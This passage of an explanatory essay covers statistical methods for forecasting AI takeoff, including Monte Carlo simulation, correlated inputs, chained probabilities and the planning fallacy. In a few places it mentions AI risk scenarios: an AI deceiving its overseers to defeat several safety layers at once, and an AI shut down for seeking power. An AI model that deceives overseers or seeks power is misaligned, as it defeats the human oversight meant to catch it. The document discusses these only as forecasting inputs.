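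The curves differ most at task lengths of weeks and years, where measurement is hardest. METR's set of tasks was already close to its limit when Lifland gave his interview. Kokotajlo had worried the previous December that METR might give up measuring longer tasks by 2027, which would make it hard to tell a steady trend from one heading towards infinity.

titotal concludes that people should not base life decisions on models with so little support, and should prefer plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that some decisions force a guess. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off, whether or not they write down a probability. But a guess about a decision does not require exact weights. In the table above, suppose the weight on shortening doublings could be anything from 20% to 60%, with the second account making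 up the difference. The chance of a takeoff in under three years then ranges from 47% to 73%, including the unknown account. If a plan is sensible across that whole range, its owner can leave the argument about weights unsettled.

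## Combining ranges into one distribution

A forecaster who has chosen an equation still has to put uncertain numbers into it. In a simple invented forecast, the length of the takeoff is the time humans would need to do the research divided by AI's speed multiplier, which is held constant to keep the arithmetic short. The forecaster's median estimates are 10 years for the research, with a 90% range of 4 to 25, and 20 for the multiplier, with a 90% range of 5 to 80. Dividing the medians gives a takeoff of half a year. Monte Carlo simulation estimates how far the true length could be from that.

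### A curve for each input

The forecaster has given three numbers for each input, but the computer needs a whole probability curve. An ordinary bell curve is symmetric, so it does not fit the multiplier, whose low end is 15 below the median and whose high end is 60 above it. A bell curve with a median of 20 and a 5% chance of falling below 5 would put the 95th percentile at 35 instead of 80. It would also give a 1.4% chance of a negative multiplier, which is impossible because the takeoff would end before it began. A uniform distribution, which makes every value from 5 to 80 equally likely, does not fit either, because its median is 42.5 instead of 20.

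Both ranges are symmetrical as ratios to their medians. The multiplier ranges from a quarter of its median to four times its median. For the research, both ends differ from the median by a factor of 2.5. A lognormal distribution has this symmetry and takes only positive values.

Another reason to expect lognormal curves is mathematical. A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve even if the individual quantities don't follow one. Speed multipliers are often products of this kind, since a forecaster may estimate separately how much AI saves by running smaller experiments, catching bugs and choosing better projects.

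A lognormal doesn't suit every input, because it can't produce a zero. For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that no further research is needed, and they handled that chance separately. For the other 85%, they considered three cases, one in which humans would need about two years and two in which they would need about five. They then replaced this mixture with a single lognormal with a median of four years.

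### Draw, divide, repeat, sort

To draw from a lognormal, the computer picks a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculates

median × e^(s × z)

where s is the spread. For a 90% range, s is the logarithm of the upper end divided by the median, divided by 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. This gives 0.557 for the research and 0.843 for the multiplier. Five rounds might look like this:

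| Research needed (years for humans alone) | Speed multiplier | Takeoff length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 40.7 | 2.2 months |
| 14.6 | 16.2 | 10.8 months |
| 10.7 | 6.8 | 19 months |
| 6.3 | 24.8 | 3.0 months |
| 20.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 months |

The median of the five results is 7.9 months, but five draws are far too few. Even with 100, the estimate of the 95th percentile would typically be off by six or seven months. With 10,000, the typical error is about 0.1 months for the median and less than a month for the 95th percentile. (Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also reports 10,000 draws for Davidson's 2023 model.) The 10,000 results have a median of 6 months, a mean of about 10 months, and a 90% range of about 1 to 32 months.

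For this equation the forecaster could have skipped the simulation, because one lognormal divided by another is also lognormal. If the inputs are independent, the squares of their spreads add:

0.557² + 0.843² = 1.02

The natural logarithm of the takeoff length has a variance of 1.02, so its standard deviation is 1.01. The 90% range runs from the median divided by 5.3 to the median multiplied by 5.3, where 5.3 is e^(1.645 × 1.01). The mean is the median times e^(1.02/2), or 10 months.

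Most takeoff models have no such shortcut. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of 1 to 25 human-years for getting from an automated median researcher to a SAR. Their formula for the next gap assumes that the total stock of research grows by the same ratio twice more, which widens the range to 2.3 to 380 years.

Lognormal arithmetic is still a useful check on larger models. Davidson's simulated takeoff has a median length of 2.9 years and an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. A lognormal fitted to those figures has a mean of about 5.2 years, close to the 5.1 years reported in *Monte Carlo analysis*, the page of results from his model.

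### Extremes and single numbers

Dividing the ends of the two 90% ranges to get a 90% range for takeoff overstates the uncertainty. The low end is the least research divided by the highest multiplier, 4/80, or 0.05 years. The high end is the most research divided by the lowest multiplier, 25/5, or 5 years. There is a 5% chance that the research takes less than 4 human-years and a 5% chance that the multiplier is above 80. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 400. Other combinations can also produce a takeoff shorter than 0.05 years, which brings the total chance to about 1.1%. The chance of a takeoff longer than 5 years is also about 1.1%, so the range of 0.05 to 5 years contains nearly 98% of the draws.

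Quoting only the six-month figure leaves out a one-in-four chance that the takeoff lasts more than a year and a one-in-26 chance that it lasts more than three years.

Using averages as inputs underestimates the average length of the takeoff. The average research requirement is 11.7 years and the average multiplier is 28.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 4.9 months, about half the true average of 10. The error arises because low multipliers lengthen the takeoff more than high ones shorten it. With 10 years of research to do, lowering the multiplier from 20 to 5 adds 18 months to the takeoff, while raising it from 20 to 80 removes only 4.5 months.

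Fixing just one input also hides much of the uncertainty. If the forecaster always used a multiplier of 20 and drew only the amount of research at random, the 90% range would shrink to between 2.4 and 15 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fixed multipliers narrow their forecast in the same way.

### Inputs that share a cause

All of these calculations assume that the difficulty of the research doesn't affect how much AI speeds it up. This is a strong assumption, since a single fact could change both inputs. For example, if the remaining improvements can only be tested in very large experiments, humans would need more years to find them, and AI would speed up the work less, because extra thinking does not make a training run finish sooner.

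To build this into the simulation, the computer draws two independent bell-curve numbers, z₁ and z₂. It uses z₁ for the research as before. For the multiplier it uses a blend of both:

ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs. If ρ is −0.5 and a draw puts the research at 17.5 years, one standard deviation harder than the median, the typical multiplier is 13 instead of 20. The takeoff then lasts 16 months, compared with 10.5 months at a multiplier of 20.

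| Correlation | 90% range of takeoff length | Mean | Chance of more than 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 1.8 to 20 months | 8 months | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.1 to 32 months | 10 months | 4% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 to 45 months | 13 months | 7% |
| −1 | 0.6 to 60 months | 16 months | 10% |

The median is six months in every row. At a correlation of −0.5, the 90% range is about 0.07 to 3.7 years, and a takeoff longer than three years is nearly twice as likely as with independent inputs. Dividing the extremes gives the right 90% range only in the last row, where the hardest research always comes with the lowest multiplier.

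The correlation could also be positive. Some research takes humans a long time because it involves a lot of routine engineering, which is where AI helps most. A forecaster who can't decide whether the correlation is positive or negative should run the simulation both ways. Simulating the shared cause is better still, by first drawing whether progress depends on large experiments and then choosing both ranges to match.

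The blend of z₁ and z₂ is a simple case of a copula, a rule that links several distributions without changing each one's shape. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) lists copulas and Monte Carlo simulation among the established techniques for modelling AI risk.

Independence matters more as the number of factors grows. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their first estimate of 5.8 for the superhuman coder's multiplier from five guesses:

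| Source of speedup | Estimated factor |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrating chips on the best project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computation | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical AIs | 0.8 to 1 |

Treating each guess as an independent lognormal with that 90% range reproduces their published range of 3.4 to 10 almost exactly. If all five factors rose and fell together, the range would be 1.9 to 18. The right range is probably somewhere between, since the same two people made all the guesses and several of them depend on how much experiments can shrink. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their actual uncertainty is larger than the published range. The gap between the two assumptions grows in models with more factors. The product of nine factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, is uncertain by a factor of 8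 if they are independent and by a factor of 512 if one cause drives them all.

Overlapping factors can also move the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much progress would speed up if everyone had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates averaged about 5x. When the same people estimated each source of speedup separately and those estimates were multiplied together, the products averaged 14x. People may have trouble separating the sources and count some of the same gain twice.

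Kokotajlo and Lifland built some dependence into their simulation. They set a correlation of 0.8 between the human-years from superhuman coder to SAR and the estimate that determines the next gap, so a simulation with a slow first step usually has a slow second one. Modellers choose such correlations, like most of the ranges, by judgement, because there are no past takeoffs from which to measure them.

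### Which input matters most

In the worked example, a forecaster with limited time would do better to narrow the range for the multiplier first. Learning the exact multiplier would leave the takeoff uncertain by a factor of 2.5 in each direction, whereas learning the exact amount of research needed would leave it uncertain by a factor of 4.

Sobol indices express this comparison as percentages. The variance of a result measures how widely it is spread. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of that variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the input's true value and nothing else. In the example, the total variance on the logarithmic scale is 1.02. The multiplier contributes 0.71 and the research contributes 0.31, so their indices are 70% and 30%.

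These indices add up to 100% only because the inputs are independent and the equation is a subtraction when written in logarithms. If the multiplier and the research requirement had a correlation of −0.5, learning the multiplier would remove 84% of the variance and learning the research requirement would remove 64%. These add up to 148% because learning either input also gives information about the other. Sampling correlated inputs as if they were independent can therefore make measuring one of them look less valuable than it is.

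### A simulation of the software loop

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses these methods to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. He calls this a software intelligence explosion, and it is the same self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues tested for. Each draw produces a yes or no instead of a length of time.

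In his model, AI's contribution to research depends on its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

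He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed one:

Efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research staff

Capability return = (growth in time horizon × software's share of it × k) / ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff)

The efficiency return is a version of the returns parameter r. In the second formula, k describes how research work is divided between short and long tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.31 for k, each doubling of AI's time horizon moves 60% of the remaining human work to AI. The elasticity σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and a low value makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck.

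Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently, 200,000 times:

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | First-order Sobol index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in efficiency | 1.33 doublings a year | 0.6 to 2.9 | Lognormal | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 1.24 doublings a year | 0.9 to 1.7 | Log-uniform | 11% |
| Growth in time horizon | 2.8 doublings a year | 2.3 to 3.4 | Lognormal | 0% |
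| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% | Uniform | 1% |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform | 2% |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform | 2% |

(A log-uniform distribution makes equal ratios equally likely, so a value between 0.6 and 0.9 has the same chance as one between 1.2 and 1.8.)

The efficiency return exceeded one in 56% of the draws, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. In another 37%, only the efficiency return fell short. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion, and he doesn't think data this noisy can support a precise probability.

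The choice of distributions affected these results. The capability return is about 3.5 when every input is at its central value, but its median in the simulation is 2.0. The median is lower because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them, so flat distributions over those ranges produce many low draws. Tadepalli estimated k at 1.31 from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. The low end of the range for k, 0.52, comes from including tasks that took more than one hour.

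Growth in efficiency explains more of the variance than the other five inputs combined. Learning those five would remove 24% of the variance, and a further 31% would disappear only if the forecaster also learned the growth in efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency are the most useful next step.

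He also suggests that a regulator could prevent an explosion by holding the efficiency return at or below one. At the central values, this would require cutting the return by about 6%. But the 95% interval for the return extends to 2.5, which would require a 60% cut. Applying a 6% cut to every draw would reduce the share of draws that pass the efficiency condition only from 56% to about 50%.

### Is independence safe here?

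Tadepalli draws the inputs independently on the grounds that they come from unrelated data sources, but some of the sources overlap. Growth in efficiency and software's share of time-horizon growth both depend on how fast algorithms are improving. A study that overestimated algorithmic progress could push both up, and the two conditions would then hold together more often than in his simulation. If the shares of 56% and 85% are right, the joint figure must be between 41% and 56%, however the conditions depend on each other.

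The growth in time horizons and the central estimate of k both come from METR's task suite. If METR's timings made long tasks look shorter than they are, time horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do, but long tasks would also seem rarer, which would raise the estimate of k. These two errors largely cancel in the formula, so drawing the two inputs independently overstates the spread of the capability return. This hardly affects the headline figure, because neither input accounts for more than 2% of the variance.

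Efficiency and staff growth matter more, and they are probably related too, because companies that hire researchers faster should find improvements faster. But even a correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the share of draws that pass the efficiency condition only from 56% to about 58%. The correlation narrows the distribution of efficiency returns, but the median is already close to one, so few draws cross the threshold. The highest and lowest returns would change more, and they determine how sharply progress could accelerate or how quickly it might fade.

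Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency improvement leaves out the disagreement between his sources. Three of the four put the improvement at between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year, while the fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, puts it at 1.1. He averaged the four estimates, giving half the weight to the highest, and then averaged each source's own uncertainty. As a result, his simulation gives almost no chance to the fourth source's estimate. Drawing from the four sources separately, with the same weights, restores that chance but still gives a share of about 57% for the efficiency condition, because the other three estimates are a little higher than the average.

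The definition of research effort affects the result more than any of these corrections. Tadepalli's central figure counts only staff. If experiment compute counts too, research effort has been growing at about 1.7 doublings a year, which he uses as the top of his range. Using that figure in every draw lowers the central efficiency return to 0.8 and reduces the share of draws that meet the condition from 56% to about 29%.

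## Combining conditions that either hold or fail

Some forecasters ask whether a fast takeoff will happen, and list the conditions it would need. A hypothetical list for a takeoff of under a year might have seven conditions: present training methods are enough, AI automates coding, AI learns to choose good experiments, chips for those experiments don't run short, new ideas don't get much harder to find, skill at AI research carries over to other fields, and nobody deliberately slows the work down.

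The chain rule gives the probability that every condition on a list holds. For three conditions it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Only the first factor is an ordinary probability. The second is the chance of B given that A holds, and the third is the chance of C given that A and B both hold. If all seven factors are 80%, the combined estimate is 0.8^7, or 21%. But if A holding would mean that AI progress is easier than the forecaster thought, and each later factor is therefore 95%, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.95^6, or 59%.

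If each of the seven conditions, considered separately, has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how their failures overlap. It is 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together, and 0 if the failures are spread out so that at least one condition always fails.

Meeting one condition can also make a later one less likely. For example, fast progress may provoke a political slowdown. If the probability of each of the other five later conditions rises to 95% but the chance of avoiding a slowdown falls to 60%, the combined probability is 37%.

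### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Silver listed six stages, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Multiplying Silver's 50% chances for the two remaining stages gives 25%.

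Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to the wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, it often starts when a forecaster uses unconditional probabilities where conditional ones are needed. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he needed to picture one who had already won a string of early contests. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages succeeded tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. They may also leave out other routes to the final outcome. Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage as Silver described it.

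People also avoid extreme probabilities. For seven conditions to have a 90% chance of all holding, each needs a probability of about 98.5%, which sounds overconfident. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single condition can't get above 48% for all seven, or 12% for all of twenty. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

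In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam criticise Silver's assumption of independence and point out that the other candidates faced difficulties too. This matters because if each of the 17 main candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, although the party was certain to nominate someone.

Silver later agreed that 2% was too low. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising the probability of each stage from 50% to about 70% would have produced an estimate in that range.

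### Correcting the inputs

By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, however long the list, if every condition is necessary and every conditional probability is right. Giving a single overall number instead doesn't remove the difficulty, because that number still implies something about each condition. One surprising nomination also doesn't show that forecasts made by multiplying probabilities usually come out too low.

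One way to get better inputs is to ask what the conditions have in common. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to speed up. If it is, each of the seven conditions has a 98% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 26% chance. Taken alone, each condition still has an 80% chance of holding, but the chance that all seven hold is 65%. If the first condition holds, it is more likely that research is easy to speed up, so the second condition's chance rises to 92%. If the second also holds, the third's chance rises to 96%.

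A forecaster can also check the estimates for consistency by reversing the order of the conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives A an 80% chance, and B a 90% chance if A holds. The chance that both hold is then 72%. If the forecaster also gives B a 75% chance overall, the chance of A given B must be 0.72/0.75, or 96%. A forecaster who would have guessed 85% has to change at least one of the four estimates.

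In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply conditional probabilities for a long chain of steps in software, hardware and politics. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%. Their standard for transformative AGI is demanding, since even superhuman AI would not meet it if it were too expensive. They reject the charge that their method is fallacious, saying that they did take earlier successes into account. For example, they give a 46% chance that chip production grows enough, and say their unconditional figure would be much lower.

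They also think success in the early steps would make disruption by regulation, war or an engineered pandemic more likely. One objection is that heavy regulation would have slowed software and chips, so a world where both have advanced quickly probably doesn't have it. Their first five steps have about a 1% chance of all succeeding, and the remaining steps, which cover disruptions, reduce that to 0.4%. The dispute therefore has a limited effect, since the estimate would be only about 1% even if nothing could disrupt progress.

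Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the result is much lower than their intuition suggests. That difference is a good reason to recheck the lowest factors and whether each step is necessary, though it doesn't show whether the estimate or the intuition is wrong.

### Alternative routes

A condition may look necessary only because the forecaster has considered just one route to the outcome. In the AI Futures Model, for example, added chips can make up for research taste that improves slowly. Suppose that in the earlier example of seven conditions, each 80% likely, there is a 50% chance of a way around any condition that fails. Each factor then rises to 90%, and the combined probability rises from 21% to 48%.

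Listing routes can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks of five routes to a fast takeoff and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one works is 41%. But if all five depend on the same unknown fact, so that they all work or all fail, the chance that at least one works is only 10%. If at most one can work, it is 50%.

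Most cases lie between these extremes. For example, there might be a 20% chance that AI research is easy to speed up. If it is, each route has a 50% chance of working; otherwise, none can work. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 19%. An enthusiast can make a fast takeoff look almost certain by adding more and more routes and treating them as independent, and a sceptic can make it look impossible by adding stages.

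The same events can form a chain for one outcome and a list of routes for its opposite. In a "Swiss cheese" model of AI risk, catastrophe happens only if every layer of protection fails, so humanity survives if any one layer holds. Someone with no idea how good four layers are might give each a 50% chance of failing and multiply these to get a risk of about 6%. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that such indifference should lead to a higher figure than it first seems to, because of how the layers relate to one another. A single ability, such as deceiving its overseers, could let an AI defeat several layers at once.

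### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

A forecaster who gives a condition 60% may be unsure whether 30% or 90% would be better. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, argues that such uncertainty should lower estimates of AI risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each of six steps between the invention of human-level AI and a catastrophe caused by AI that humans can't control. Bates then averaged the answers for each step, giving extra weight to those near 0% or 100%. The averages ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

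The survey also provides a small test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because respondents estimated the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the direct average was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%. On these averages, splitting the question into steps lowered the answer by only about a fifth to a quarter. But respondents gave both kinds of answer in the same survey, so they may have tried to make them agree.

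Bates then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, an average based on multiplying the results instead of adding them. It is so low because high answers can't make up for a single low one. If one answer is 10%, the product is only 10% even when the other five are 100%.

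That explains why low results are common, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. In 200 cases, about 100 would have a 1% risk and produce one catastrophe, and the other 100 would produce 25. The total is 26 in 200, or 13%, which is the ordinary mean of the two risks. Their geometric mean is 5%, and anyone who bet against a catastrophe at those odds would lose money on average.

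A single probability should therefore be the mean. Whether uncertainty changes the mean depends on how the conditions are related. Suppose there are six conditions, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 90% or 30%:

| What the forecaster assumes | Median of the product | Mean of the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every probability is exactly 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Each is 90% or 30%, independently of the others | 2.0% | 4.7% |
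| All six are 90% or all six are 30% | Anywhere from 0.07% to 53% | 27% |

With independent draws, uncertainty lowers the median and leaves the mean unchanged. The mean and median stay close if each probability is known to within a few percentage points, but move apart when some could be several times lower than others. Bates also drew the answers independently, and the ordinary mean of the simulated results was about 9.7%. This is lower than 18.7% because the survey averages were geometric means of odds, not because uncertainty reduced the risk. Multiplying the ordinary averages for the six steps would also give about 9.7%, so splitting the question into steps may have lowered the answer by more than a quarter.

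In the last row, uncertainty raises the estimate. If the first condition holds, the chance that all the probabilities are high rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the probability of the second condition from 60% to 75%. People who commit the multiple-stage fallacy fail to make this adjustment. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Bates also concedes that 1.6% may not be the right betting odds, and puts more weight on the spread of results. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be worth a lot of money, and a plan for an average risk may suit neither case. But in this survey, a low draw means only that one person gave a low answer. The simulation also combines one person's answer on the first step with another's on the second, which produces sets of beliefs that perhaps nobody holds.

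A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's forum version, defended taking the geometric mean of odds when several equally well-informed people disagree, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to the practice. Pooling people's opinions is a different problem from working out what one person's uncertainty implies.

### Conditional trees

A chain follows only the branch on which every condition holds. A tree also follows the branches on which some of them fail, so it doesn't leave out other routes to the outcome. With one condition C and one outcome U, the overall probability is

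P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this structure to find which future events would change people's minds about AI risk. The researchers, who worked mainly at the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

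Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose questions for a longer survey. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those questions, and 11 experts answered a few each. They estimated the probability of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a person's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and would raise that to 60% if some event happened. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, learning whether it happens reduces the forecaster's uncertainty, measured by entropy, by about 9% on average. If the event has a 1% chance, the average reduction is less than 1%.

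By the superforecasters' ratings, the interview questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The survey also showed where the two groups disagreed. The experts' average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. In the table, ×2 means that the event would double a person's estimate:

| Event | Experts: chance and effect | Superforecasters: chance and effect |
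| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 37%, ×1.9 | 16%, ×13 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 54%, ×1.4 | 38%, ×2.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety looks poor | 19%, ×4.2 | 38%, ×1.3 |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 46%, ×1.5 | 34%, ×0.8 |

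The last event would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a lack of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI. So two people can assign similar probabilities to a condition and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

The samples were too small to rank individual questions reliably. The ×13 in the first row comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That event therefore accounted for half of their total risk estimate.

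To build a full tree, seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the risk of extinction in each. A spreadsheet showed them the overall risk implied by their answers, which averaged 0.94%. They gave a 2.8% chance to the combinations in which experts judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible soon and AI also causes over a million deaths without an effective response. They put the risk of extinction in those cases at 6.2%, so these combinations accounted for nearly a fifth of the overall risk.

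Two of the seven respondents had raised their overall estimates about fourfold since the main survey, perhaps because of events in between or because they had worked through the combinations. Each extra event also doubles the number of combinations in a tree, so the seven conditions for a fast takeoff would produce 128. A forecaster would probably have to build the tree from the two or three most informative conditions and estimate the combined effect of the others on each branch.

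## What goes wrong when every factor is given its best case

Giving every factor its best case makes the forecast takeoff too short or too long, depending on whose best case is used. For AI developers, the best case is that experiments work, chips arrive on time and each improvement leads quickly to the next. Assuming all of this makes the forecast takeoff too short. It comes out too long if the forecast uses the best case for a government writing rules or a team testing AI for dangers, which is a slow takeoff with obvious warning signs and early public resistance.

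A hospital that relies on the developers' best case might stop training radiologists and then wait ten years for the AI that was supposed to replace them, while a regulator who relies on the preparers' best case might plan a three-year consultation for a takeoff that lasts one year. In the earlier example, which divided research time by a speed multiplier, the two best cases were takeoffs of 18 days and five years, both very unlikely under the forecaster's own ranges.

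### Adding up the most likely values

A forecaster who gives every stage of a takeoff its most likely length can underestimate how long the takeoff will last, even without being especially hopeful. Suppose a takeoff has five consecutive stages, and the length of each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 months and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely length of a stage is 4 × e^(−0.64), or 2.1 months, but the mean is 4 × e^(0.32), or 5.5 months.

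| Value used for every stage | One stage | Five stages added up | Chance that the takeoff is no longer than this, if stages are independent | If all stages run fast or slow together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 2.1 months | 10.5 months | 1% | 21% |
| Median | 4 months | 20 months | 28% | 50% |
| Mean | 5.5 months | 27.5 months | About 60% | 66% |

The average length of the whole takeoff is the sum of the stages' average lengths, 27.5 months, whether or not the stages are independent. Medians and most likely lengths don't generally add up this way. If the stages are independent, the takeoff's median length is about 25 months and its most likely length is about 21 months, twice the sum of the five stages' most likely lengths.

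A stage is shorter than its most likely length only 21% of the time, because most of a lognormal curve lies to the right of its peak. Five independent stages all manage this about once in 2,300 trials. (The table gives 1% for a total under 10.5 months because a very quick stage can make up for a slower one.)

Stages that finish early will not make up for those that finish late. A stage with a most likely length of 2.1 months can save at most 2.1 months, but it has about a 6% chance of taking at least a year longer than that. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) finds the same pattern in public investment, where the errors do not cancel because costs overrun on average and a few projects overrun enormously.

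In the same distribution, the average takeoff lasts 27.5 months, but about 45% of takeoffs finish in under 24 months if the stages are independent. A safety team that needs 24 months to prepare may look at the average and wrongly conclude that it has a few months to spare.

Work done in parallel causes a related problem. Suppose a company cannot train its next model until it has both a new data centre and a new training method, and each has even odds of being ready within a year. If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 25%. With the same spread of 0.8 for each, the median wait is nearly 19 months for both, and about 30 months for five such requirements. If one cause determined when all of them were ready, the median would still be 12 months.

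*Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates* cites research finding that people generally overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Large projects rarely meet several requirements at once. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the expected benefits. So fewer than one in five of the projects that finished on budget also finished on time.

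### People predicting their own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar tasks have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for three predictions by telephone, and the course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

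| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The students took 64% longer than their best estimates. The full delay was even longer, because the averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. About half of the students missed even their worst-case date, so that date was closer to a median. A takeoff forecaster's "pessimistic" figure could also be closer to a median than to a worst case. The students' predictions were still informative, since those who expected to finish later generally did.

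In another of their studies, students expected to finish a piece of coursework in 5.8 days and took 10.7. On average they were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues also asked students to think aloud while predicting. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and past problems 1%.

An obvious remedy is to make people imagine what could go wrong. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked 81 students to describe how they would complete an assignment in either a best case, a worst case or a realistic case. The worst cases contained nearly six problems on average, and the realistic ones about half a problem. Independent raters judged the realistic cases much closer to the best cases than to the worst.

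The students then said when they really expected to finish. The scenario they had written made no significant difference to their predictions. All three groups expected to finish one to one and a half days early, but on average they finished at the deadline. In later experiments, writing both a best and a worst case did not help, in either order. Asking for a plausible bad scenario did not help either, in an experiment on filing tax returns. Newby-Clark and colleagues think people discount such scenarios partly because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome any obstacle.

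Large organisations also run late and over budget. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. In preliminary results from an Oxford study, dams took 45% longer than planned on average. He thinks planners learn too little from earlier projects because they see their own as unique. Some promoters also have a motive to understate cost and time, since a cheap, quick project is easier to get approved. An AI company looking for investors has a similar motive to promise rapid progress.

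### Forecasting somebody else's work

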